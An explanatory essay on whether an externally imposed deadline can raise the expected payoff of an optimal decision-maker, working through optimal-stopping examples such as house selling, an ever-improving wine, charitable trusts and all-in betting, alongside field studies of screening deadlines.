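# Can an outside deadline make an optimal agent better off?

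## What a deadline changes, and what "optimal" means

A deadline is a rule, set from outside, that an agent must stop or act by a certain time. Decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose given its aims and beliefs, seems to imply that such a rule can do an optimal agent very little good. Anything the agent can do under a Friday deadline, it could also do by Friday without one. If stopping by Friday were the best plan, an optimal agent would choose it anyway, and if another plan were better, the deadline would only get in the way.

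Most people believe that deadlines affect real people differently from optimal agents. *Behavioural interventions to increase uptake of FIT colorectal screening in Scotland (TEMPO)* (Robb, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 40,000 adults were sent one of eight versions of a bowel-screening invitation, 5,000 adults per version. Six versions added a sentence suggesting a date for returning the home test kit, one, two or four weeks away. People given a date returned their kits sooner, especially around that date, and the programme had to send fewer reminders. It is less clear whether more people took the test in the end. Among those given the two-week date and no other addition, 68.0% returned a usable kit within three months, compared with 66.0% of those sent the ordinary letter (confidence interval for the difference 0.2 to 3.9 percentage points). For the three dates combined,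 again with no other addition to the letter, the trial gave little evidence of any effect at three months.

Other field experiments found similar effects. Lieberman, Gneezy and colleagues, in *The effect of deadlines on cancer screening completion*, found that deadlines raised screening completion among 7,711 people. Altmann, Traxler and Weinschenk (2022), in *Deadlines and Memory Limitations*, gave some patients of a dental clinic a deadline for arranging a check-up. These patients were more likely to act, and acted earlier, than patients without a deadline.

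The most famous evidence that outside deadlines help is weaker than it used to be. In 2002 Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people will set themselves deadlines with penalties, and that some deadlines imposed by others work even better. In their proofreading study, participants had three weeks to correct three texts, and those given evenly spaced deadlines by the experimenters did best. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the study with 124 participants and found that the deadlines made a negligible difference on all three measures of performance. The journal version, published in *Psychological Science* in July 2026, has the same result. Deadlines can also do harm. Hyndman and Bisin cite an experiment in which Burger and colleagues offered participants $95 for 75 hours of study over five weeks. Over 60% finished when they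 had only the final date to meet, compared with about 40% when they also had weekly targets.

So the effect is neither large nor universal, but the puzzle arises as long as some people do better when a rule takes options away from them, and there is decent evidence that some do. Whether they are a counterexample to the argument about the perfect planner depends on exactly what the perfect planner does.

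### Policies and their values

Utility is a number assigned to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a choice is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability the agent gives to that outcome.

A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does at every time and after every observation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call this an agent function, which maps each possible history of observations to an action. Two examples are "stop on Friday" and "stop on the first day somebody offers more than £50,000, or on Friday if nobody has". A policy can therefore include its own deadline, so the planner in the opening argument doesn't need an outside one. The value of a policy is its expected utility, judged at the start.

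Most of the puzzle appears in the simplest kind of decision over time, the stopping problem, where the agent's only choice in each period is to stop and collect a reward or to continue. Ferguson, in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, defines such a problem by a sequence of random observations, a reward for stopping after each observation, and a reward for never stopping. In his first example, a person selling a house receives one offer a day, pays a cost to obtain each offer, and cannot go back to an offer after refusing it.

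Put numbers on it. Let every price between £0 and £100,000 be equally likely, let each offer cost £12,500, and count utility in pounds. The seller has to bring in at least one offer. What should he do? Ferguson's chapter *Applications. Markov Models* has the solution. Once the seller has refused an offer, his position is exactly what it was at the start, because the refused offer is lost and he has already paid for it. Write V for the best expected return from the start. Continuing is then always worth V, so he should accept any offer of at least V and refuse the rest. At the right V, the expected gain from one more offer just covers its cost. With prices on a scale from 0 to 1 and cost c per offer (for c up to one half), that condition is

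(1 − V)² / 2 = c, so V = 1 − √(2c).

Here c is one eighth and V is one half. The seller should take the first offer of £50,000 or more. On average he will wait for two offers, pay £25,000 for them and sell for £75,000, which leaves him £50,000.

That £50,000 is the value of the policy. It is also the value of the problem, which means the least upper bound of the values of all available policies: the smallest number that none of them exceeds. A policy is optimal when its value equals the value of the problem. The definition says "least upper bound" and not "maximum" because the two can come apart:

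- Choose a whole number n from 1 to 10 and receive 1 − 1/n. The maximum is 0.9, at n = 10.
- Choose any whole number n from 1 upwards and receive 1 − 1/n. The least upper bound is 1, and no choice reaches it.

The second line describes a problem that has a value but no optimal policy, because for any n the agent picks, n + 1 would have been better. The agent therefore can't be blamed for failing to choose an optimal policy.

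The remaining term is the horizon, the number of periods in which the agent can still act. The house seller's horizon is infinite, but he still has an optimal policy, so an infinite horizon does not by itself rule one out. Now suppose a court orders him to sell by a given day, taking that day's offer if he has not sold earlier. With one day, the value of the problem is £37,500, the average offer less the cost of getting it. The value is about £44,500 with two days and £47,400 with three, and it rises towards £50,000 as the deadline is moved later. In some stopping problems, the values with a deadline do not approach the value without one. A further chapter, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, gives conditions under which they do.

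### Three things "better off" can mean

A more stubborn seller holds out for £90,000, which only one offer in ten reaches. On average he will wait for ten offers, pay £125,000 for them and sell for about £95,000, so his policy has a value of minus £30,000. If the court orders him to sell on the first day, he expects £37,500, which makes him £67,500 better off.

The deadline greatly raised the value of the policy this seller actually follows. But it lowered the value of the problem from £50,000 to £37,500, because the order rules out the policy that was worth £50,000. When people report that a deadline did someone good, they nearly always mean that it raised the value of the policy that person follows. The claim that a perfect planner has nothing to gain from a deadline is about the value of the problem, and it applies to a particular person only if their policy was already worth as much as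 the problem. The stubborn seller's policy was worth £80,000 less than that, and the court's order could help him only because of the shortfall.

"Better off" can also mean that things turned out well. Suppose an agent may bet on a fair coin toss, winning £3 on heads and losing £1 on tails. Betting has an expected value of £1 and declining has a value of zero, so betting is optimal. But the betting window closes before the agent reaches it, and the coin comes up tails. The agent is £1 richer than it would have been without the closing time. Even so, the closing time cut the value of the problem from £1 to zero, and betting was still the optimal policy. When the odds are known, a single result is no evidence about optimality. Russell and Subramanian make the general point that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs.

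In large trials, by contrast, most of the luck averages out. The Scottish trial had 5,000 people in each group, so its result is closer to the value of the policies people actually follow. But it measured return rates rather than utility. To get from one to the other, we have to assume that returning the kit sooner leaves patients better off by their own standards, which is fairly safe for most patients, though not for all.

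### Kinds of deadline

The court order is the simplest kind of deadline. The agent must stop by time T, and the payoffs for stopping at any time up to T are unchanged. In this report, "deadline" has this meaning unless stated otherwise. A deadline can also be a date after which the agent gets nothing, such as the closing date for a grant application. Russell and Subramanian use this second sense, treating deadlines mainly as constraints on the utility function, so that actions after the date make no difference to utility. The two kinds are equivalent for an agent who knows the date, as long as stopping in time gives at least as high a payoff as letting the date pass.

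Many real deadlines penalize lateness but still allow it. Hyndman and Bisin call these "soft" deadlines, and call those that admit no late submission "hard". The proofreading study of 2002 used soft deadlines. Participants earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late, so each day's delay cancelled the earnings from ten errors. Suppose the house seller faces a fee of £12,000 for each day after the first instead of a court order. His best policy is now to accept any offer of £30,000 or more, and the value of the problem is £42,000. That is less than he had with no deadline but £4,500 more than the £37,500 he would have under a forced sale on day one. The £4,500 is option value, the value of being able to decide later with more information. The hard deadline removes all option value, while the soft one preserves some because the seller can pay to wait for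 another offer when the first is poor.

An agent may also not know when the deadline will come. Ferguson gives the example of a job that must go to one of a series of processors before an unknown deadline. Each processor's worth becomes known when it arrives. Suppose that worth is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that there is always a four-in-five chance of the next processor arriving before the deadline, and that the job earns nothing after the deadline. The best policy is then to accept the first processor worth at least one half. The only drawback of waiting is the risk that the deadline comes first, which has the same effect as discounting all later rewards.

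Whether a random deadline comes with a warning matters a good deal. Russell and Subramanian distinguish deadlines announced by a signal, which an agent can still meet if it responds at once, from deadlines with no signal. Their example of the second kind is an author who keeps improving a paper while a rival may publish first. The author may be left with nothing, which is a harsher rule than a forced sale at an unknown time, where the seller still gets that day's offer. The payoffs have to reflect which rule applies.

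All these deadlines act on one agent alone, but if other people can see the date, they can plan around it too. A buyer who knows that the seller must sell by Friday may well offer less on Thursday than they would have without the deadline. This breaks the condition that payoffs up to T stay the same, even though nobody changed the payoffs directly. A known last round can change how both sides act. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Russell and Subramanian call it a troubling fact that, over a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited powers of reasoning have defection as their only equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Others' responses can also help the agent, so a deadline that others can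 see may raise or lower what the agent can expect.

### Deadlines with something attached

Some deadlines come with a reward for meeting them. Altmann and colleagues varied rewards along with dates at the dental clinic, and Lieberman and colleagues tested deadlines both with and without money. A bonus changes the problem itself, so a perfect planner can gain from a rewarded deadline even when the deadline alone would make him worse off. If the house seller gets £20,000 for selling on the first day but must sell that day, the value of the problem rises from £50,000 to £57,500. If he is offered the same bonus but is free to wait, the value is £62,000. The whole gain therefore comes from the bonus, and the compulsion costs him £4,500.

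Information has a similar effect. Ferguson compares a problem with and without permission to use the result of a preliminary coin toss. An agent that may use the result can still follow any rule that ignores it, so its best outcome is at least as good as it would be without the toss. If the notice of a deadline also contains information the agent can use, any gain from that information has to be separated from the effect of having to stop.

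The Scottish letter is hard to classify on these terms. It asked patients to return the kit within two weeks "or as soon as possible", but late kits still counted. There was no penalty for lateness or reward for speed, so strictly it was not a deadline. Some patients may have read the request as news that the test was urgent, which would have changed the problem they faced. For others it may have worked as a prompt. Robb and colleagues name forgetting and procrastination as known barriers to home screening. A patient who meant to do the test that week but would have forgotten without the letter was not following an optimal policy before it came.

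## Why a deadline cannot help an agent that already plans optimally

A deadline could help a patient who would otherwise have forgotten the screening test, but it cannot help an agent that already follows an optimal policy, because that agent can act early without one. Ariely recalls telling students in the first class of term that they would write three papers over a twelve-week semester and could choose their own deadlines, which they could not change afterwards. Late papers would lose 1% of the grade per day, but students could hand papers in as early as they liked. One student asked whether it wouldn't make sense to pick the last possible date.

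An earlier deadline cannot help a student who already plans perfectly. If her paper is due on the last possible date, she can submit it in week four, eight or twelve without penalty. If it is due in week four, she can still submit it then, but she is penalized for submitting it in week eight or twelve.

### The proof

Write Π for the set of all policies open to the agent without a deadline, and Π(T) for the policies in that set that are certain to stop by time T. Let V be the value of the problem without the deadline, so that no policy in Π is worth more than V. Let V(T) be the value of the problem with the deadline, which is the least upper bound over Π(T) alone. Every policy in Π(T) is also in Π, so no policy in Π(T) is worth more than V either. Therefore

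V(T) ≤ V.

The inequality V(T) ≤ V holds however well or badly anybody plans. Suppose an agent follows an optimal policy when it has no deadline, so that it achieves exactly V. Under the deadline it follows some policy in Π(T), and every such policy is worth at most V(T). Since V(T) is no more than V, the deadline cannot make the agent better off.

Textbook definitions make the rules allowed under a deadline a subset of those allowed without one. In the lecture notes *Optimal Stopping of Markov Chains*, a finite-horizon problem allows only rules that are certain to stop by period N, while an infinite-horizon problem allows every rule that is certain to stop eventually. The objective is to minimize cost, and the notes show that the lowest achievable cost never rises as N increases.

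A deadline may lower the agent's expected payoff or leave it unchanged. To put numbers on an example from the notes, suppose a buyer holds a quote of £200, and each further quote is equally likely to be £100 or £200. If each further quote costs £30 to obtain, the buyer should keep asking until somebody offers £100. His expected total spending is £160 with no deadline, £170 if he may ask for only two more quotes, £180 if he may ask for one, and £200 if he must buy now. If each further quote costs £60, he should buy at once, so a deadline doesn't change what he does or spends.

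The argument applies to any constraint that only removes policies. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews applicants in random order, must hire or reject each on the spot, and wins only by hiring the best one. The slides *Optimal Stopping* consider an employer who may not hire any of the first j applicants. Extending the ban to one more applicant can't raise the employer's best chance of winning, since every policy that obeys the longer ban also obeys the shorter one.

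### Where the conditions enter

The proof needs five things to be true:

1. The agent could already have stopped by T.
2. The payoff from a policy does not depend on what other people expect the agent to do.
3. The agent's preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that the plan it ranks best now is still the one it ranks best when the time comes to carry it out.
4. An optimal policy exists, and the agent follows it.
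5. Thinking is free.

If the agent could not already stop by T, Π(T) is not a subset of Π. Suppose a tenant has signed a two-year lease that she can't break, and a court orders the lease to end after one year. The order gives her a way out that she did not have, even though it looks like a deadline. She may well be better off, however carefully she planned.

The proof assumes that each policy is worth the same with the deadline as without it, which can be false if the deadline changes what other people expect. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version in which somebody removes one driver's steering wheel before the game. That driver can now only go straight, and an opponent who knows this does best to swerve.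 The driver could always have gone straight, but doing so was worth less when the opponent expected him to swerve. The post also counts how often removing one of a player's options helps in small games. It usually helps that player less than a third of the time, and helps the other player about half the time. These shares vary with the size of the game and don't show how often real deadlines help.

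If either of these conditions fails, V(T) may exceed V. The remaining three connect V to what the agent actually achieves.

Dynamic consistency is necessary because the proof uses each policy's value at the start. An agent whose ranking of policies changes on Thursday may abandon the policy it chose on Monday, and then it does not get the value of Monday's policy. Herweg and Mueller (2008) observe in *Performance of Procrastinators* that a rational person with time-consistent preferences would not welcome restrictions such as having to give presentations at several stages of a work project, though these restrictions can be reasonable for people who impulsively procrastinate.

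The inequality V(T) ≤ V holds even when no policy reaches V. In that case, any policy the agent chooses is worth less than V, and a deadline might lead it to choose a better one. The next section covers this case. When an optimal policy does exist, a deadline could still help an agent that doesn't follow it, such as the stubborn house seller.

Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent by maximising over all possible agent functions, including those that no real machine could compute in time. In their chess example, a program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move in each position but lose on the clock. No real player can follow a policy of instantly playing the best move, so the value of that policy is the wrong standard for comparing a real player's results with and without a deadline.

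### A worked example

Under the same rules, the house seller now pays much less to see each offer, 0.02 on a price scale from 0 to 1. *Applications. Markov Models* shows that an optimal rule exists whenever the offers are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, as they are here. The formula from that chapter gives V = 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so he should accept the first offer of at least 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so on average he sees five offers and pays 0.10 for them. The offers he accepts average 0.9, so he nets 0.8 on average, which matches V.

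Now require him to sell by a given offer. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this truncation, and the way to solve it is to work backwards from the end. At the last offer he must take whatever comes, which is worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 before he sees it. With two offers to go, he should refuse the first if it is below 0.48, because 0.48 is what going on is worth to him. In general, if going on is worth A, he ends up with either the present offer or A, whichever is larger. *Optimal Stopping* shows that for uniform offers the average of that larger number is (1 + A²)/2. The slides assume that offers are free, so here we subtract the cost of seeing one:

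value with one more offer allowed = (1 + A²)/2 − 0.02.

Starting from 0.48, this gives

- two offers: (1 + 0.2304)/2 − 0.02 = 0.595
- three offers: (1 + 0.3543)/2 − 0.02 = 0.657
- four offers: (1 + 0.4318)/2 − 0.02 = 0.696
- five offers: (1 + 0.4843)/2 − 0.02 = 0.722.

All of these are below 0.8, as the proof requires, and the value stays below 0.8 however late the deadline is. If the value with some deadline falls short of 0.8 by g, allowing one more offer shrinks the shortfall to 0.8g − g²/2, which is never zero. Every deadline lowers this seller's expected payoff because, under his best rule, he might not have accepted an offer by then. For example, he has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of wanting to refuse all of the first five offers.

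The deadline also changes which offers he should accept. With a deadline at offer 5, he should hold out for at least 0.696 at the first offer, 0.657 at the second, 0.595 at the third and 0.48 at the fourth, and then accept any fifth offer. A seller who kept asking for 0.8 until the last offer would lose more from the deadline than he has to.

Part of the damage comes from the rule that the seller can't return to an offer he has refused. *Applications. Markov Models* shows that with no deadline, the right to return is worthless, because the best policy never uses it. With a deadline at offer 2, the right raises the value of the problem from 0.595 to 0.629, because the seller can, for example, refuse a first offer of 0.7, see a 0.3, and return to the 0.7.

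The seller therefore loses option value. The lecture notes *Examples of Stochastic Optimization Problems* describe a price-search model in which a buyer decides in advance how many quotes to collect, and report the criticism that a buyer who got the lowest possible price first would pointlessly keep searching. If our seller could return to earlier offers, he could likewise collect n offers and take the best. His average payoff would be n/(n + 1) − 0.02n, which is highest at six offers, where it equals 0.737. This fixed schedule was already one of his available policies, and it is worth 0.063 less than deciding after each offer whether to stop.

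A second seller accepts only offers of at least 0.98. One offer in fifty is that good, so without a deadline he goes through 50 offers on average. At 0.02 per offer, this costs him 1.00. His average sale price is 0.99, so his policy loses 0.01 on average.

With a deadline at offer 5, he has to take the fifth offer if he has refused the first four. If he still refuses anything below 0.98 before then, he refuses all four with probability 0.98⁴ = 0.922. His expected price is therefore 0.078 × 0.99 + 0.922 × 0.5 = 0.538. He sees 4.80 offers on average, at a cost of 0.096. That leaves 0.442, so the deadline is worth about 0.45 to him.

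| Must sell by | Best possible value | Value to the seller who holds out for 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Offer 2 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| Offer 3 | 0.657 | 0.461 |
| Offer 4 | 0.696 | 0.451 |
| Offer 5 | 0.722 | 0.442 |
| Offer 10 | 0.778 | 0.399 |
| Offer 20 | 0.798 | 0.324 |
| No deadline | 0.800 | −0.010 |

The two columns move in opposite directions as the deadline gets later. The optimal seller does best with the latest deadline he can get, while the stubborn seller does best if he has to sell on the first day.

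In this example a deadline at offer 20 is nearly harmless to an optimal seller, but deadlines can do more harm in other problems. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* contains a counterexample that we can describe with a coin. Somebody tosses a fair coin once a day until it lands heads. An agent who stops on the day of the first head loses nothing. An agent who stops on any other day n loses 2ⁿ − 0.1, and one who stops before the first toss loses 0.9. With no deadline, the agent should wait for heads, which will come eventually, and lose nothing. With a deadline on day n, an agent who waits for heads has a 1/2ⁿ chance of not seeing one in time and losing 2ⁿ − 0.1, which makes the expected loss more than 0.9. However distant the deadline is, the agent does better to stop at once and lose 0.9.

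### Preparation

Somebody who knows that a project can't be abandoned may invest more in it beforehand, which might seem to undermine the proof. *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (Jaag, 2026) shows, for charitable foundations, that this better preparation doesn't make up for the lost freedom when a single decision maker both invests and decides when to stop.

In Jaag's model, a founder first builds capacity, such as a skilled team, which is worthless if the foundation closes. The founder then learns whether conditions are good or bad. Leaving aside what the capacity contributes, operating has a positive value in good conditions and a negative value in bad ones. A perpetual charter requires the foundation to continue in both cases, while discretion allows it to close. According to Jaag's Lemma 1, discretion is at least as good as the charter if one decision maker with the same aims throughout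 chooses both the investment and the closure, and nobody else's decisions depend on whether closure is allowed. This holds even when the founder chooses the best investment separately for the charter and for discretion.

A perpetual charter can appear to add value if a founder with discretion wrongly assumes that the foundation will close in bad conditions. Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely, and operating is worth £1 million in good conditions and minus £1.2 million in bad ones. The founder can build capacity to raise the value of operating, at a cost that rises with the square of the value added. Adding £1 million costs £0.25 million, and adding £2 million costs £1 million. Under a perpetual charter, the founder should build the larger capacity, which makes the foundation worth (3 + 0.8)/2 − 1 = £0.9 million. Under discretion, a founder who assumes closure in bad conditions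 should build the smaller one, which makes it worth 2/2 − 0.25 = £0.75 million. The charter therefore appears to be worth an extra £150,000.

But the assumption that a founder with discretion would close in bad conditions was right only for the smaller capacity. With the larger capacity, operating in bad conditions is worth £0.8 million, so the founder would stay open. Discretion with the larger capacity is therefore worth £0.9 million, the same as the charter. If operating in bad conditions were instead worth minus £3 million, the charter would be worth nothing and discretion would still be worth £0.75 million.

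Lemma 1 is mainly about a ban on stopping, but its reasoning also applies to a deadline, which bans continuing, because a founder with discretion can make any investment and then do whatever either rule would require. Jaag's introduction states the benchmark for all irrevocable commitments about lifespan and adds complete observation to the conditions. A fixed closing date can be worth having once somebody else does the investing or the stopping, for example when later boards would keep a foundation open for their own benefit.

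### A deadline that changes the utility function

So far the deadline has only removed policies. Russell and Subramanian instead define a deadline as a constraint on the utility function. Actions after the date do not affect utility, and an action that ends the episode yields the same utility at any time before the date. They compare a deadline with a starter's pistol, which also marks a known moment and differs only in the utilities of acting before or after it.

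Under this definition, giving an agent a deadline means giving it a new utility function. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the problem's definition, so the agent then faces a different problem. The subset proof does not compare different problems, because it requires each policy that stops in time to have the same value with the deadline as without it.

The house seller example shows how a comparison can go wrong. The paper's definition of a deadline makes waiting free until the deadline, and the paper treats a steady cost of time as a separate kind of problem. The seller's 0.02 per offer is a steady cost. Applying the paper's definition to him would mean dropping the 0.02, and the best achievable values would then be as follows.

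| | No deadline | Must sell by offer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each offer costs 0.02 | 0.800 | 0.778 |
| Offers are free | 1 (no policy reaches it) | 0.861 |

Within each row, the deadline lowers the value. The seller's value does rise from 0.800 before the deadline, with costs, to 0.861 after it, without them. But the whole gain comes from the offers being free, so the rise doesn't show that a deadline helps an optimal agent.

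The conclusion of the proof still holds if the deadline changes the utility function only by lowering the utility of stopping late, as a fine does. Every policy is then worth the same as before or less, so the value of the problem can't rise. The proof no longer guarantees this if the new function raises some payoffs or describes different aims. If a deadline makes someone start to care about punctuality for its own sake, their utilities before and after are not on a common scale. Comparing their policies before and after then requires choosing one utility function and judging both by it.

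### What follows when a deadline does help

The proof also implies that if a deadline raised the expected utility an agent achieved, judged by one utility function throughout, then at least one of the five conditions failed.

The deadlines people choose are also evidence about whether they meet the five conditions. An agent who met all five would have no reason to set itself deadlines with penalties, as people did in the studies by Ariely and Wertenbroch, because an early binding date would add a risk of penalties and bring no benefit. Ariely and Wertenbroch take the choice as a sign that people recognise their own self-control problems, which would mean that dynamic consistency was the condition that failed. This is plausible, but the choice alone does not establish it. A student might also pick early dates to impress the lecturer, in which case the benefit would come from how other people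 respond to the dates.

The inference goes in one direction only. A failed condition makes it possible for a deadline to help, and often the deadline does harm anyway. Take any seller who holds out for a fixed price s, and let v be the value of that policy without a deadline. If he has to sell by offer n and otherwise keeps to his price, the policy is worth

v + sⁿ⁻¹ × (0.48 − v).

So the deadline helps him only if v is below 0.48, the value of selling on the first day. If each offer costs 0.02, he must be holding out for more than 0.96. A seller who holds out for 0.9 is making a mistake, since his policy is worth 0.75 and he could get 0.80. But a deadline at offer 5 would reduce that 0.75 to 0.57. In this problem, people who are slightly too patient are nearly always better off without a deadline.

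Not every failure means that the agent chose badly. The seller who holds out for 0.98 did, because another policy was no harder to follow and had results he would have preferred. The tenant with the unbreakable lease didn't, because she couldn't have left earlier. The driver in the game of chicken may have chosen as well as anyone could, given what his opponent expected. An agent for whom thinking takes time or effort may use its limited time as well as possible and still fall short of the perfect policy. Cases of shifting preferences are harder to judge, since an agent can choose what it ranks best on Monday, do the same on Thursday, and end up with something it would have rejected on Monday. Where no optimal policy exists, falling short of V is not in itself a mistake, though an agent may fall much further short than it needed to.

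## When waiting longer always looks better

The standard example of a problem with no optimal policy comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who published it in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but his EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Pollock's question, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints, is when its owner should drink it.

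Suppose the wine is worth n/(n + 1) to its owner if he opens it on day n, and nothing if he never opens it. It is worth 0.5 on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. Waiting from day n to day n + 1 adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is always more than zero, so whatever day he picks, the next day would have been better. But if he waits for ever, he gets nothing, which is worse than opening the bottle on any day. The value of the problem is 1, but no policy achieves it.

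The agent who could choose any whole number n and receive 1 − 1/n had the same difficulty. But the wine's owner chooses one day at a time, so he can reach the worst policy by steps that each look reasonable.

### A deadline for the wine

If the owner must open the bottle by day T, his best policy is to open it on day T, which is worth T/(T + 1). This value is always below 1, consistent with the proof, and rises towards 1 as the deadline gets later. But the deadline gives the owner an optimal policy where he had none, and this may change what he does. The table shows the effect of a deadline on day 10, assuming he then follows his best policy.

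| Without a deadline he would open the wine | Value without a deadline | Value with a deadline on day 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| on day 3 | 0.750 | 0.909 | +0.159 |
| on day 99 | 0.990 | 0.909 | −0.081 |
| never | 0 | 0.909 | +0.909 |

The deadline forces the third owner to open a bottle he would never have opened. The first owner can still open his on day 3, so he gains only if the deadline makes him reconsider. It might, because he had to pick a day arbitrarily when no day was best, and now one day is best. Advice to wait until day 10 would be less effective, since an owner who thought about it would see that day 11 was better still.

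Without the deadline, none of these owners had an optimal policy, but some chose better than others. The owner who planned to open his bottle on day 99 was within 0.01 of the value of the problem, while the one who never opened his could have done better by picking a day at random.

An owner who can commit himself doesn't need the deadline. He could pay somebody to open the bottle on day 1,000, even if he objects at the time, and get 0.999. But he still has no best day to choose, because the day after would always be better.

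### Comparing today with tomorrow

The owner who never opens his bottle may be following a rule that works well in many other problems. Each day he compares opening the wine today with opening it tomorrow, and opens it only if today is at least as good. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this the one-stage look-ahead rule. In general, the rule is to stop as soon as the payoff from stopping now is at least the expected payoff from stopping exactly one stage later.

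The same chapter proves that the rule is optimal if there is a deadline and the problem is "monotone", which means that once the rule requires stopping, it also requires stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent observes in the meantime. The wine problem is trivially monotone because the rule never requires stopping before the deadline. With a deadline on day 10, the owner who follows the rule waits until day 10 and opens the bottle, which is the best he can do. Without a deadline, following the same rule means he waits for ever and gets nothing. Ferguson calls the rule "the worst of all stopping rules" in two examples with this structure, for the same reason.

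Ferguson also shows that if an optimal rule exists and looking one stage ahead favours continuing, then continuing is optimal, because at least one policy that continues is as good as stopping at once. The owner of the wine relies on this result every day, but it doesn't apply to his problem, which has no optimal rule. Each day, some policy of waiting does beat opening the bottle now, but it doesn't follow that he should wait every day.

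The policies "open on day 1", "open on day 2" and so on approach the policy "never open", because all of them after the fiftieth tell the owner to wait on day 50, and the same goes for any other day. Their values approach 1, but "never open" is worth 0. Bartha, Barker and Hájek call this pattern "discontinuity at infinity" in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, and study it mainly through Satan's apple, a puzzle about an agent who can't bind its later choices. A deadline ends the sequence of policies at day T, so there is no limit policy for the owner to end up following.

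### The charitable trust

Landesman (1995), in *When to terminate a charitable trust?*, describes a problem similar to EverBetter Wine for people who want their money to do as much good as possible. The money in a trust earns compound interest, and there will still be people in need later, so whatever closing date the founders choose, they could have helped more people by choosing a later one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, cite Landesman's trust as a realistic variant of puzzles like Pollock's wine and their own "Trumped".

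Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives a numerical version of this problem. A foundation has $100 million to spend on people with an incurable disease. Each treatment gives one person complete relief for a year and will always cost $100 in real terms. If the foundation spends everything now, it can pay for a million treatments. If it instead invests the money at 3% a year above inflation, it can pay for 4.4 million treatments after 50 years or 19.2 million after a century, but it pays for none if it never spends the money.

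The foundation might try to avoid this problem by spending only its interest, which would pay for 30,000 treatments a year for ever. The total would grow without limit, so it would eventually exceed the total from closing on any single date. But if the trustees first saved all the interest for 24 years, they could then pay for about 61,000 treatments a year for ever, and by year 48 they would have funded more treatments than if they had started at once. Saving for longer would eventually beat that plan too, so the trustees would face the same problem when choosing when to start spending.

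*The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a donor who tells the executors of a trust to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible. If it can always do more good later, executors who follow the instruction never give any of it away. A donor can prevent this by setting an end date, as Benjamin Franklin did when he left money to Boston and Philadelphia in two 200-year trusts (Carosa, 2017, *The tale of two trusts*). Under the puzzle's assumptions, 201 years would have been better than 200, but 200 was far better than no end date, because the trustees would then always have preferred to wait.

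The trust is a harder problem than the wine in one respect. The wine's owner can get almost all the available value by waiting until day 99, but no date is nearly good enough for the foundation, because at 3% another 24 years always doubles the number of treatments. Extra money matters less and less to a rich person spending it on himself, but the foundation's second million treatments would relieve as much suffering as the first.

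### Staking everything

Chance adds something new. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a gambler called Bob who has a 60% chance of winning each bet and stakes all his money every time. Let a win double his stake, and let him start with £1. After T rounds he has £2ᵀ if he has won every time, which has probability 0.6ᵀ, and otherwise he has nothing. His expected wealth is

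2ᵀ × 0.6ᵀ = 1.2ᵀ pounds.

After ten rounds this comes to £6.19, but he has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. After twenty rounds it is about £38, and that chance is about one in 27,000.

If Bob wants as much expected money as possible and knows he has exactly T rounds, he should stake everything every time, as a comment under *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* argues. We can check this by working backwards. In the last round, each pound he stakes is worth £1.20 on average and each pound he keeps is worth £1, so he should stake everything. A pound at the start of the last round is therefore worth £1.20. In the round before, a pound he stakes is worth £1.44 on average and a pound he keeps is worth £1.20, so he should stake everything then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

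Without a deadline, Bob has the same reason to play again after every win. If he always does, he is certain to go broke, because the probability of winning T times in a row shrinks to zero as T grows. So a limit of ten rounds is worth £6.19 to him if he would otherwise never stop. Without the limit, he could do better by deciding to quit after eleven rounds, which would be worth £7.43.

A policy can be worth nothing even though longer and longer stretches of it are worth more and more, because the limit of the expectations need not be the expectation of the limit. Bob's expected wealth after T rounds comes entirely from the case where he has an unbroken winning streak. Each extra round multiplies the probability of that streak by 0.6 but doubles the prize, so his expected wealth grows without limit as T increases. If he never stops, the streak would have to last forever, which has probability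 zero, so his wealth settles at zero with probability one and the expectation of that limit is also zero.

The calculation would be valid if some quantity with a finite expectation were at least as large as Bob's wealth at every round. The smallest quantity that is always at least as large as his wealth is the most money he ever has, which is £2ᵐ if he wins m times before his first loss. Its expectation is 0.4 + 0.48 + 0.576 + …, which is infinite because each term is larger than the last, so no quantity meets the condition.

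Ferguson and Klass (2010), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, found a similar trap in the house-selling problem. The usual proof that the seller should accept the first offer above a fixed price assumes that offers have a finite variance. Ferguson and Klass examine offers with a finite average but infinite variance. In an extreme case, they construct a selling rule that is certain to end in a sale. For this rule, multiplying the chance of selling at each stage by the average payoff there, and summing over all stages, gives plus infinity. Yet a seller who used the rule repeatedly would see his average payoff fall towards minus infinity. Judged by this long-run average, the fixed-price rule is still the best.

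The LessWrong post takes Bob's case as a reason to distrust expected value, which it calls "a terrible statistic for this problem". The alternative in its title is Kelly betting, which means staking the fraction of one's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. At these odds the fraction is 20%. With six wins in ten rounds, the most likely number, a Kelly bettor turns £1 into £1.22, while Bob loses everything.

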